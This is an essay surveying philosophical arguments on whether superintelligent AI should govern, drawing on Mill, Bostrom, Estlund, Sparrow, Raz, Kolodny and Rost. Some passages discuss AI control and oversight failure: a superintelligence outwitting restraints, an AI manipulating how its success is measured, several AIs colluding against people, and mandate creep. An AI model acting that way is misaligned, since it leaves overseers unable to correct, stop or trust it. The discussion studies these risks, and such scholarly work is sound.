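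*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) clearly states the harm version. In the future it describes, an AI far more intelligent than today's offers people relief from the tiredness of making decisions. They become "happy slaves", a phrase from the title of a book by Don Herzog, and let the AI choose their dinner, their partner and their vote. The paper predicts little resistance, arguing that people already give up liberty very easily for convenience. In this scenario, people submit to the AI because doing so is restful, and its superior rank hardly matters.

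Rule by AI could harm people by taking away their purpose without leading them to refuse it, just as people who need exercise still take the lift. Those who raise the usefulness objection often assume otherwise, arguing that because humans need a purpose, they would never accept such rule. The harm would lead people to refuse only if they foresaw it and minded it more than they valued what they gained. They would probably also have to act early, because if Mill was right about the Romans, a people whose faculties have decayed for two generations no longer has the energy to rebel. But in the early years the benefits of AI rule would be new and obvious, and the decay would barely have started.

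### Three psychological needs

Modern psychology has a more precise account of what people might lose. *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) argues that everyone has three basic psychological needs: to feel effective at what they do (competence), to feel connected to other people (relatedness), and to experience their actions as their own (autonomy). Ryan and Deci compare these needs to food and water, because plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another.

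Much of the evidence comes from experiments on intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake. Praise for good performance and having a choice increased it, while deadlines, directives, imposed goals and payments for doing a task reduced it. Feeling competent raised people's motivation only when they also felt that they were acting freely. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, report that support for the three needs strengthens motivation across many levels of education and many cultures.

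Ryan and Deci define autonomy as a feeling of volition, rather than independence, so a person can have it while depending on someone else. A diabetic acts autonomously if she keeps to her doctor's strict diet because she sees the point of it, but not if she does so only because her husband checks the cupboards. Ryan and Deci arrange motives on a scale that runs from obeying because of rewards and punishments, through guilt and pride, to endorsing a rule and fitting it in with one's other values. Acquiescence in a machine's rule would belong near the bottom of this scale and acceptance near the top. So if the hierarchy-and-status argument is correct and people would willingly accept the machine, their need for autonomy might still be met fairly well, even though it looks like the need that such rule would most plainly violate.

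A machine could help people to endorse its rules. In a laboratory experiment that Ryan and Deci describe, participants were more likely to adopt a boring task as their own when the experimenters gave them a meaningful reason for it and supported their autonomy and relatedness. An AI could explain every regulation to each citizen in terms that matter to that citizen, which a human government can't do. But an AI that good at explaining its rules would also be alarmingly good at persuading people to do other things.

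Competence is more threatened. The planner can hardly feel effective at planning roads when the machine correctly overrules him every time they disagree. But people can feel competent without being the best in the world, as weekend tennis players do. They need tasks that are hard enough to be interesting and in which effort changes the result. Relatedness seems the least threatened, since a machine that sets taxes doesn't stop anyone from having friends. Mill would have disagreed even about this, because he thought that public work turned neighbours into allies, and that people who never share any see each other only as rivals.

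Some early research on AI use fits this view. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students who had handed their judgement to AI described the resulting work as empty and hollow. One said that nobody in the group felt they knew more than the AI did. The researchers interpret these accounts as signs that the students' needs for autonomy and competence had gone unmet. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults answering an online questionnaire linked dependence on chatbots to a decline in users' abilities. Both studies rely on self-reports, so they can't show that anyone's abilities declined, and studies of unemployment, games and motivation test the loss of purpose more directly. Still, the students felt hollow after handing over their judgement, and the prospect of feeling that way hadn't stopped them from doing it.

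Self-determination theory supports the harm version much better than the refusal version. It predicts that people whose needs go unmet will feel worse, but not that they will foresee this. Ryan and Deci report that many people put great weight on wealth, fame and image, and that achieving these goals does little for their well-being. If people can spend decades pursuing things that don't satisfy them, they could presumably also vote for government by AI even if it would leave their needs unmet.

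### The humans in Banks's Culture

The most famous fictional test of the objection is the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels where superintelligent machines called Minds run the starships and artificial habitats. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) names Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman as declared admirers of Banks's fiction, so several of the people funding advanced AI have this picture of life under it in mind.

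In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks describes a society where nobody has to work and human labour is more or less a hobby. Citizens can call a referendum on anything, and a machine usually carries out the result. A starship's Mind needs no crew, so the humans aboard have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

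Banks recognised this difficulty. He wrote that people hate to feel exploited but "also hate to feel useless", and that a stable civilisation has to let them contribute something. The Culture's answer is Contact, an organisation that intervenes in less fortunate civilisations, supposedly for their own good. Its good works let everyone at home feel "vicariously useful".

Yudkowsky didn't think this was enough. In 2008 and 2009 he wrote a series of posts on "fun theory", his name for the question of what would make a future worth living in. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he complained that people in the Culture face few real challenges, because anyone who wants something can ask a Mind for it. His main complaint was that the humans aren't the main characters in their own story. He compared them to the four children in C. S. Lewis's first Narnia book, who help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch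 even though Aslan could have managed without them. The Culture's humans need to be needed, but the Minds can do without their help. Yudkowsky thought that giving them "cute little roles" that any Mind could perform better in an instant wouldn't solve the problem.

*The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (2025), an experiment on people who help AI agents, partly supports him. It found that helping improved people's well-being only when it met their needs for autonomy and competence. A Mind that invented chores for its passengers would therefore have to let them refuse and give them something they could do well. But the experiment doesn't show that an AI has to need the help, which mattered most to Yudkowsky.

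In 2001 Yudkowsky was exasperated by people who disliked the Sysop, his proposal for an all-powerful guardian, but his later objection to the Minds sounds rather like theirs. He still accepted superintelligence in principle. He wanted the first one to have no conscious experience, partly so that it would not replace humans as the main character. Existing people could then grow more intelligent at a comfortable pace, perhaps becoming Minds themselves, and decide what to do with the galaxy.

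In the comments, Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was only stating his own intuitions, which differed from those of other readers and probably even more from those of humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky asked what else one could do about basic values except describe the images that evoke them. That's a fair defence of the post as an account of what he cared about, but it leaves the refusal version with very little support, because we can't infer how billions of people would vote from one man's distaste for the Culture.

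Another reader said he wouldn't be the main character of the story anyway, and asked why he should care. Most people could say the same. A nurse in Leeds doesn't direct the course of history now, so she wouldn't lose that role if a Mind replaced the prime minister. She might still want a human to direct it, just as football fans care who wins without playing themselves. But that is a wish for her species to matter, and she could have it without feeling useless in her own life.

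A third reader compared the Minds to plumbers. We want to choose our own goals, but we don't feel diminished when we call someone to fix a broken tap. On this view, a population could keep the useful work of deciding what it wants and leave the rest to the machine. Banks's referenda work roughly like this. But in politics, goals are rarely so easy to separate from means; for example, people find out how much they care about a quiet street when they learn what a bypass would cost.

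### A world that needs no human effort

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if everything went well with AI. He imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom separates two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure, with education for hobbies, art, sport and conversation. In deep redundancy, even the things people do to improve themselves become pointless. People have no reason to go running or to study, because tiny robots condition their bodies while they sleep and an AI edits new knowledge straight into their brains.

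Bostrom explained why this worried him in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024). People have always had to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and he compared such necessities to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together. He wondered whether people would turn into contented blobs without these necessities.

AI could make people deeply redundant without governing them. In the interview, the host asked Bostrom to assume that humans kept AI reasonably well under control, and the problem of purpose still arose. This weakens the refusal version. Voters who rejected an AI government to stay useful would also have to reject AI doctors, builders and teachers, because these would make them redundant even if they remained free and governed themselves.

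Bostrom calls his first remedy artificial purpose. A golfer sets herself the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes without carrying it there by hand, and that ban gives her something to do. People in a perfect world could adopt similar goals that ban asking the AI for help. One of Yudkowsky's readers recalled a scene in Banks's *Look to Windward* in which a composer asks a Mind whether it could write music as good as his. It could, and they go on to discuss why people climb mountains when they could take a helicopter. Many people already knit jumpers that a factory could make better for a tenth of the price.

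Golf can satisfy the need to strive but not the need to be useful, because nobody else depends on where the ball goes. Bostrom has a second remedy for this. If a friend you care about wants you to do something yourself, no machine can do it for you, so you have a real purpose. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, gave the example of a wedding speech, which would disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it was. Bostrom thinks many traditions are similar, since they would lapse if robots performed the rituals.

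Human government could survive on the same basis. If citizens wanted other citizens to decide their affairs for its own sake, human politicians would be useful no matter how much better a machine could do the job. But a clumsy pandemic policy does far more harm than a clumsy wedding speech, because it kills people. Voters would have to value being governed by humans a great deal to accept those deaths knowingly, and the refusal version depends on how many of them would.

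The harm version raises the question of whether lost purpose makes a life worse overall. Hammerton discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed at the good in a way that produces something of value. If machines produce all the value, nobody meets that condition. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that wouldn't be enough. He also suggests that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for any shortage of meaning. As Hammerton points out, this requires some way to weigh pleasure and beauty against meaning, which Bostrom doesn't provide. A parent whose child no longer dies of leukaemia might gladly accept a little aimlessness in return, but without one, we can't say whether people who accepted such a life had made a mistake.

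Chace, another reviewer, doubts that a solved world could ever exist, because every problem people have solved so far has revealed several new ones. Even if that is true, the new problems wouldn't keep people useful, because machines that are better at solving problems will be better at solving the new ones too.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) is more hopeful about life after work, and cites retired people as an example of how to build an identity on something other than a job. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because most retired people have a working life to look back on and many help look after their grandchildren.

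### Status in small circles

Part of what people enjoy about being useful is being better at something than others are, and no ruler could give this to everyone. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. Economic growth can keep making both yachts longer, but one of the billionaires will always be disappointed. The same is true of any wish to rank above others, because one person can rise only if someone else falls. Every human government has failed to satisfy such wishes, so the same failure is not a special objection to a machine government. A machine might, however, make it impossible for any person to be the best at the things it did, which would matter most to the few who had a chance.

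Everyone else may hardly notice, because they measure themselves against people they know. In *Dunbar's Function*, Yudkowsky cites a survey in which Harvard students preferred earning $50,000 when their peers earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 when their peers earned $200,000. He argues that people would find it easier to be the best at something important in a community the size of a hunter-gatherer band, usually 30 to 50 people. If self-worth comes from small circles like these, a machine far above everyone does it little harm, just as recordings of Maria Callas don't trouble the best singer in a village choir. This reply fits well with the hierarchy-and-status argument, since both assume that people stop comparing themselves with anyone far enough away.

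However, people don't care only about rank. A reader of the post pointed out that people migrate to rich countries, where they often have lower status than they did at home. There is also a limit to how many small status hierarchies people can invent. Yudkowsky admitted that being the best at "playing tennis using a football" would be easy and feel a bit artificial.

A more serious problem is that local status protects people's pride better than their usefulness. Suppose a doctor is the best of the six in her valley, and her patients start consulting an AI instead. She is still the best of the six, but if she wanted to be needed, her rank won't make up for losing her patients.

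Mill would have expected passivity to damage relations inside the small circle as well. He thought that people who strive for something tend to feel goodwill towards those who already have it, while people who want it but don't try to get it become envious. If he was right, people who never resented their machine ruler might resent their neighbours more than ever, especially if the machine decided who got the better houses.

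### A ruler that leaves people room

Probably the best reply to the harm version is that a wise machine will know that people need to strive, and will leave them something to do. Mill anticipated this reply. He imagined a despot who allowed a free press, let towns manage their own affairs and consulted elected councils, but kept control of taxation and the final decision. Mill agreed that this would prevent much of the harm. But sooner or later public opinion would turn against one of the despot's policies. If he gave way, he would no longer be a despot, and if he didn't, he would have to suppress the opposition or fight it until he lost.

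A superintelligent machine might be better than a king at avoiding that confrontation, but it would still have to decide what to do when people used their freedom badly. For example, it might let a town choose the site of a new school, and the town might choose a bad one. If the machine then quietly rerouted the buses and redrew the catchment areas until the result matched its own plan, the residents would have debated the question without influencing the outcome.

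In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky worked through a version of this problem with money. An AI wants you to make at least $1,000,000 and predicts that you will make $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250. Although you seem to have earned 99.975% of the total yourself, your work made no difference to the outcome, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing. Now suppose a different AI gives you $1,000,000 regardless of what you earn, and you earn $999,750 on top. You end up with $1,999,750, and every dollar you earned made you a dollar richer. The second AI helped you far more but left your choices with more influence over your life. Welfare systems face the same issue when a benefit falls by a pound for every pound someone earns.

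So the amount of help matters less than whether the ruler adjusts it to cancel out what people do. Yudkowsky tentatively proposed a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes. He observed that nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because gravity makes no exceptions and engineers have learned to work with it. This is close to Worley's "Unix" scenario, which Yudkowsky had thought people might find easier to accept than the Sysop. One reader replied that rules good enough to improve human life might be so complicated that only an intelligent mind could apply them, which would put people back under a ruler that was harder to recognise.

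Leaving people room to make a difference also means letting them make things worse, and the more important the decisions they keep, the more of the machine's superior judgement goes unused. A machine could limit the damage by leaving them only small decisions, such as what to plant in the park. That might have partly satisfied Mill, who thought that even the smallest public function did people good, but it probably wouldn't satisfy the road planner.

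*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* recommends specialised AI tools over systems that make decisions on people's behalf. It also recommends that communities agree democratically on limits to their own desires, so that technology doesn't set them. People would then decide how much AI does. Under a wise despot, the ruler decides how much the people do, and Mill thought that citizens would never forget it. However much they did for themselves, they would hold their liberty "on sufferance", because the ruler could take it back at any time. A citizen with plenty to do and a strong sense of purpose could still object to that, but her objection would be about freedom.

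## The dispute over whether a better ruler has a right to rule

Mill's citizens have liberty only as long as their ruler allows it. Their complaint is like that of a tenant without a lease, who can still worry about a landlord who keeps the rent low and makes repairs quickly, because he could put her out whenever he liked. The complaint concerns the ruler's right to be in charge, not envy or boredom, so better government wouldn't answer it. People who want machines to govern tend to reply that the alternative is government by other people.

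### The case against human government

In *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, Bartlett (2016) took it as beyond dispute that humans have governed themselves dismally. He listed human failings that he thought machines lack. Some are cognitive: people have limited intelligence and memory, organise information badly, can't grasp very complex problems as a whole, and make mistakes. Each generation has to relearn what the last one knew. The others are psychological. People pursue their own group's interests, let emotion override reason, and are too arrogant about their species to judge it honestly. Many also have what Bartlett called political obsession, a love of belonging to a side and fighting the other one.

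Most people can keep only five to nine unrelated items in mind at once, and Bartlett doubted that a mind with that limit could manage a world of nearly 200 countries. He complained that Americans must pass a test to drive a school bus but not to be president. He also compared governments to drivers. When a driver dies because she joined a motorway without checking for a car coming the wrong way, hardly any other drivers learn from it, but a network of self-driving cars could pass the lesson to every car.

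Bartlett was more confident that people should accept government by AI than that they would. He noted that they had let computers take over financial markets and navigation with little protest, but he expected pride and political obsession to make government much harder to give up. People enjoy elections as a contest and like to believe that their opinions affect the result. He also conceded that people who faced up to their failings might learn to govern themselves well without machines.

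Bartlett compares real people with an imagined machine, but some real software has had failings too. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is a simple statistical model. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports that an investigation found large racial disparities in its predictions, and that later research found it no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. A far more capable system might avoid these faults, but an advocate would have to show that it did. Bartlett also relied on a table of presidents' IQs from the "Lovenstein Institute", which is an internet hoax.

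A bigger gap is that Bartlett deliberately set aside the debate over what good government is, saying only that it must be intelligent, reasonable, efficient and effective. A government could close every village school intelligently and efficiently. Parents who objected wouldn't necessarily be confused or overexcited, since they might value the schools more than the government does.

### Expertise and the right to command

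In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) agrees with supporters of expert rule that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do. He even finds democracy implausible at first sight, since nobody would take a vote on how to treat a dying patient. But he denies that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls inferring a right to rule from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

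A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's skill. Most people have never consented to their government, so its right to rule needs some other basis. It needs authority, which Estlund defines as the moral power to oblige people to do things by commanding them. It also needs legitimacy, which he uses narrowly to mean that enforcing its decisions is permissible because of how it reached them.

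In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan at Cato Unbound, Estlund asked readers to imagine that whoever knows best may rule. Whether Catholics had a right to govern everyone else would then depend only on whether Catholicism was true. That seems wrong even to many people who believe Catholicism is true, and he argued that the same reasoning is no better when applied to economists.

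Estlund argues instead that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including those that are mistaken. Objections from people who are crazy or vicious don't count, so a racist can't defeat the justification for a law by rejecting equality. But an atheist's objection to Catholic rule counts even if the atheist is wrong about God.

Accuracy still matters under this test. A coin toss would treat all voters equally, but nobody thinks it could settle the law. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner just because he disagrees with the verdict, even if the jury got it wrong. The verdict binds him partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. Similarly, Estlund thinks democracy has to be better than chance and the most accurate of the methods that all reasonable people could accept. In his view,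 a more accurate method that fails the test has no claim to replace it.

Reasonable people might all accept an AI as an expert at some tasks. If it had predicted floods correctly for twenty years, few reasonable people would deny that it was good at predicting them. But a hospice nurse and a disability campaigner may agree on every medical fact about assisted dying and still disagree about the law, and neither has to accept that the machine is a moral expert. Estlund also thought people could reasonably suspect that an expert class shares some bias that nobody has identified yet. They could suspect that a machine's training had given it such a bias.

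A defender of AI rule might answer that Estlund's examples all put some citizens above others. A Protestant under Catholic rule has to obey his neighbours, but under an AI his neighbours would have to obey too. This would make an AI easier to accept than a council of economists, but only until it had to decide a question like assisted dying. Any decision, including keeping the existing law, would favour some citizens' deepest convictions over others'.

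Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test came close to a circular defence of democracy. He has a point, since Estlund leaves open which views are reasonable, and a democrat might define "reasonable" to suit democracy. But someone who drops the test has to explain why true believers shouldn't rule everyone else.

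The philosopher Jason Brennan has another reply, which Caplan reported in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not have power over other people, not that experts deserve power because they are experts. This is a better version of Bartlett's case because it makes human failings a reason why humans may not rule, but it doesn't show that an AI may. Similarly, if every driver in a village fails the driving test, there is good reason to keep them all off the road, but that doesn't entitle the one good driver in the next village to take their cars.

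In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff rejects expert rule without using Estlund's test. He argues that an expert's authority is meant to make up for the unreliability of the people who obey, so it fails if obeying the expert exposes them to much the same problem. Voters who can't tell a good pension policy from a bad one may be equally unable to tell a good pension-setting AI from a bad one.

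### A kind master

Even if an AI somehow passed Estlund's test because every reasonable person trusted it, Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, would call its rule a disaster. His argument comes from republicanism, an old tradition (unrelated to the American party) in which a free person is someone without a master. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the tradition to ancient Rome, where a slave with an indulgent owner was still a slave. His modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. She is still unfree in this respect because she speaks by her employer's permission.

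Sparrow takes his definition of domination from Pettit's earlier work. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the agent to take account of the other's interests and opinions. A government that taxes its citizens need not dominate them, because citizens of a working democracy can contest the taxes and remove the government.

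A superintelligent AI could interfere in almost anything people did, and those who worry about such machines usually assume that it could also outwit every attempt to restrain it. If so, only its goodwill would stop it from mistreating people, and anyone who depends on another's goodwill in this way has a master. Sparrow concludes that making AI friendly, which many researchers treat as the central problem, would leave humans in the position of Minsky's pets, free only as long as their owner allows it.

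Sparrow considers a few replies. One is that the AI might interfere only when it was good for people, but a benevolent dictator does that too. Another is that it might ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, as a civil service does for a parliament. He sees some merit in this but thinks listening isn't enough. Citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to stop the government, and in the last resort overthrow it, and they couldn't stop or overthrow a superintelligence.

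The hardest case for him is an AI that is certain never to want to harm anyone, which he admits pushes republican ideas to their limits. He says people remain at the machine's mercy if it could still do harm should it ever want to, but might keep their freedom if its design made such a wish impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and the limit might lock in a mistaken idea of what people need. He also wonders whether a machine with such limits would be an agent at all. If it weren't, it could no more dominate people than gravity does, which is close to what Yudkowsky hoped for when he compared the Sysop to a law of physics. But this is hard to achieve under Pettit's definition of an agent, which covers any system that reliably reaches a goal in varying circumstances by keeping track of them, because an AI that couldn't do that would be useless as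 a government.

Critics have worried that, on this view, everyone is always unfree, since your neighbours could band together against you tomorrow. Pettit replies that a group that might form does not yet dominate you. You are dominated only when an existing agent has the power to interfere with you and knows it. By this standard, an AI that controls everyone's bank accounts dominates people now, while one that might gain control in ten years doesn't yet. But a superintelligence that knew it could take over whenever it chose would dominate people even if its official job was a minor one, such as recommending bus routes. Refusing to let it govern would not end that domination, which explains why Sparrow questions the wisdom of researching AI at all.

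He allows that in some circumstances people should perhaps give up their freedom and become an AI's pets, but says they should recognise this as a threat, not a promise. His argument shows that people would lose something even under the kindest machine, but not how much suffering they should put up with to keep it.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the most useful support for the view that a better ruler has a claim to obedience. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that authorities exist to help the people who obey them.

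A captain bringing a ship into an unfamiliar harbour in fog already has every reason to avoid the rocks, and she will avoid them more reliably by following the harbour pilot's orders than by trusting her own judgement. According to Raz's "normal justification thesis", this is the normal way to justify the pilot's authority over her. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies the idea to AI and lists two further theses of Raz's. Under these, the pilot's orders should rest on reasons that already apply to the captain, and they should replace her own judgement rather than add to it. If she weighed each order against her own guess about the rocks, she would lose most of the benefit of having a pilot.

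A superior AI seems well placed to meet this test. It could help a farmer keep his river clean and a minister avoid a banking crisis, and both already have reasons to want those things. The farmer wouldn't need to understand the chemistry. But the test compares the AI with each person on each subject, so it could have authority over the farmer about fertiliser but not about how to raise his daughters.

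*The Service Conception* also explains Raz's independence condition, which requires that, on the matter in question, it be better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. Most people would rather choose their own spouse, even if an AI would choose a better one. Anyone who agrees with Mill will say the same about much of politics. Even a perfect AI couldn't settle this dispute by performing well, because people disagree about how much performance matters.

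Stephen Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that Raz's thesis itself offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. Suppose your sister is so good with money that you would retire ten years earlier if you did whatever she said. You would be foolish to ignore her, but she would still have no right to order you to sell your car, and you wouldn't wrong her by keeping it. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the thesis also fails to capture when a democracy is legitimate. If a fair vote sets your taxes slightly too high, most people think you should pay them, even if you could have worked out a fairer figure yourself.

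Darwall's objection seems right to me about final authority, but Raz's account still explains why following a superior machine could be sensible.

The farmer can have excellent reasons to do what the AI says about the river and still be free to stop. Like prestige, such reasons support the lower levels of delegation better than the top one.

### Rule with no person on top

Sparrow compares people under a superintelligence to slaves, pets and the subjects of dictators, all of whom have a person above them. Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that people mind having someone above them, and that much of our political thinking rests on a claim not to stand below anyone else in a social hierarchy. Sharp (2023) explains in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* that Kolodny applies this even to a just state that makes everyone better off. The state has vast and inescapable power over its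 citizens, but it is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

For Kolodny, inferiority can mean that someone has power over you, has more power over third parties than you do, or is held in higher regard for no good reason. Various conditions can make it harmless: the inequality is brief or easy to escape, officials have no more discretion than their jobs require, and everyone has an equal chance to influence how officials use their power.

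Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, repeats that only natural individuals can stand above or below one another. If an AI governed with no person controlling it, its power would not make any citizen inferior to anyone. Citizens would also have equal influence over it, because none of them would have any. In this one respect, an AI technocracy could do better than an elected president, who is a person and so can stand above other people.

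Kolodny isn't committed to welcoming rule by a superior AI. By Pettit's account, he grants that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable, but finds inferiority to a person more obviously so. Pettit thinks this reverses the priority, because slaves suffer primarily from their masters' power and secondarily from their low rank. A hypothetical case helps separate the two views. A woman lives alone on an island where a machine decides each morning whether she may fish. It always lets her, and nobody outranks her, but she still has to ask. If that seems wrong, the complaint doesn't depend on having a person above her.

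The line between people and machines may not stay clear. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI without feelings could in principle be a person if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life. They don't think any current system qualifies. Such an AI still wouldn't be a natural person, so Kolodny could exclude it, but he would need to explain why the difference matters. He suggests that our dislike of inferiority descends from the pecking orders of social animals. That might explain why people mind being below other people in particular, though the Extropians who pictured the Sysop as a tribal chief seem to have felt the same dislike towards a machine.

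### The people who own or steer the machine

In practice, somebody will have chosen the machine's goals and trained it, and somebody will probably be able to update it or switch it off. Suppose a company supplies the AI that sets a country's welfare payments, and its executives can have engineers shift money from pensioners to parents overnight. The pensioners are then subject to the executives, who rule through the machine. Kolodny's theory covers this case. He says that people with more opportunity than others to influence the frameworks that shape everyone's lives have power over the rest, and that the natural remedy is to make that influence equal.

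Private companies already have some of this power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) points out that they set the norms for speech, visibility and access on a massive scale, often outside the institutions the public recognises as having authority, and calls the result "power without recognized authorship". According to *Automatic Authorities* (2024), those who exercise power should have the authority to do so within the institution concerned. A welfare minister's software supplier lacks that authority, even if the minister has it. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) considers whether the public could write the principles an AI must follow, instead of leaving them to the company that builds it.

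Sparrow suspects that money has also affected the debate. Many who write about friendly AI get funding from organisations or rich individuals with great power over other people, and he thinks this may make them slow to see a benevolent dictatorship as a dictatorship. That is speculation about motives, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

Rama, in *Examining a Benevolent Dictator Artificial Intelligence (BDAI) Takeover Scenario*, notes that elites have historically backed dictators in the hope of gaining influence, and would be unlikely to install an AI that took their influence away. If so, the AI they are most likely to install is one they expect to steer.

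Defenders of machine rule therefore face a dilemma. If a few people control the machine, everyone else is subordinate to people who have all the failings on Bartlett's list. If nobody controls it, Kolodny's complaint no longer applies, but the machine becomes the unchecked master that Sparrow describes.

Giving every citizen an equal share of control would avoid both problems, but equal control requires more than an occasional vote. Sharp observes that a bondsman is hardly better off for choosing his next master together with a million others. He thinks Kolodny can meet this objection, because Kolodny also requires regular elections and tight limits on officials' discretion. For an AI, citizens would need a regular and informed say over its goals, and the power to stop it. An AI under that much control would no longer have the final say. But the power to stop it would not protect citizens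 if they couldn't tell when to use it.

### When the governed cannot judge the governor

Rost argued in April 2026 that theories of good government all assume that rulers and ruled have roughly the same kind of mind. He calls this assumption cognitive comparability and says nobody had needed to state it. A central banker knows far more about interest rates than a member of parliament, but the member can hire an economist and follow the explanation.

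Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited job, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. Human institutions keep every other power, can suspend or end the AI's role, and must renew its mandate regularly. He assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. He then applies six tests, trying each one first on an existing institution.

| Test | Existing example | Problem with a far more capable AI | What a solution would need |
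|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS in American sentencing | Citizens can't follow its reasons | New political theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its explanations or results | Mainly technical progress |
| Correction and shutdown | Roman dictators, with a six-month limit | It must accept limits that it could overcome | Technical progress, perhaps |
| Non-domination | The European Commission | Its unchecked power comes from the ability gap itself | New political theory |
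| Limited scope | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Success creates pressure to widen its job | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

Much of this depends on why people can't follow the machine. The company behind COMPAS kept the software's workings secret for commercial reasons, but a court could in principle have read them. Rost calls this opacity and thinks better tools may fix it. Incomprehensibility is worse, since people could see every step of the reasoning and still fail to follow it. He expects this to be the normal case, because a machine limited to reasoning that humans can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth consulting.

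That last step doesn't always hold, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. People who could never solve a sudoku can still confirm that a completed one is correct. A machine might find a timetable that no human planner would have thought of, and the passengers could still see that the trains connect. Rost's argument is much more convincing for decisions like pension reforms, which are harder to check.

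Raz's approach also has a problem here. People can follow an authority they don't understand if they can check its record, as the captain can ask how many ships her pilot has run aground. But people governed by a superintelligence couldn't compare their country with the same country governed by humans. The AI could also anticipate how people would measure its success and influence the measurements. Rost adds that the AI might be the only one able to tell whether the measurements still captured what people cared about, so people would have to ask it whether it was governing well.

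When one existing safeguard fails, another can work in its place. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else when the term ends. Rost argues that with a far superior AI, the safeguards weaken together, because explanations, questioning and penalties all depend on overseers who can judge its performance. Legitimacy and non-domination weaken for the same reason, since people who can't judge a decision can't properly accept or contest it. A constitution could list all five as separate checks on the AI, but they would all depend on people's ability to judge it.

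An obvious objection is that Rost took his tests from theories of democracy and freedom, so a superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the tests, which wouldn't happen if the tests were rigged. This only partly answers the objection, because none of those institutions is superhuman. His better reply is that each failure may reveal a limit in the theory rather than a fault in the machine. Someone who judges rulers only by their results could accept that and ask for a new theory, but would still need a way to find out what those results were.

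Rost leaves open that some such arrangements could work. He suggests using several AIs that check one another, and giving them only work whose outcomes people can assess. Using several AIs would help if one broke down, but people would still have to trust the AIs not to all make the same mistake or cooperate against them. Limiting AIs to work people can assess would exclude many of the problems people most want their help with.

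It would also be hard to enforce. A legislature that saw the AI handle one treaty brilliantly would have a good reason to give it another, and in an emergency people might let it exceed its mandate and approve afterwards. Each new transfer of authority could be lawful and supported by good evidence, but together they could leave human institutions with very little to decide.

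## The view that authority passes by habit, without a decision

On the drift view, most authority would pass to machines without a vote, through small choices by people who weren't thinking about who should govern. This differs from the case of a legislature that gives an AI one treaty after another, because the legislature votes each time.

Suppose a county gives its road planners a program that suggests repairs. In the first year the planners check every suggestion. By the third year they check only the ones that look odd, because the program is usually right and they have other work to do. When one planner retires, the county saves money by not replacing her, and new recruits learn to run the program but not to plan roads without it. Contractors begin to hire crews based on its forecasts. By the tenth year the program is in effect running the roads, although nobody ever proposed that it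 should. When residents turn against it, the council finds that dropping it would mean two winters of potholes while a new team learned the job.

The process starts when a machine makes decisions better than people do, or just more cheaply. People defer to it, and their skills and institutions for managing without it weaken. Eventually, going back would take more money and effort than anyone is willing to spend. Deferring is often sensible. A driver who follows her phone through a strange city loses nothing at the time, but she has a problem later if she can no longer find her way without it.

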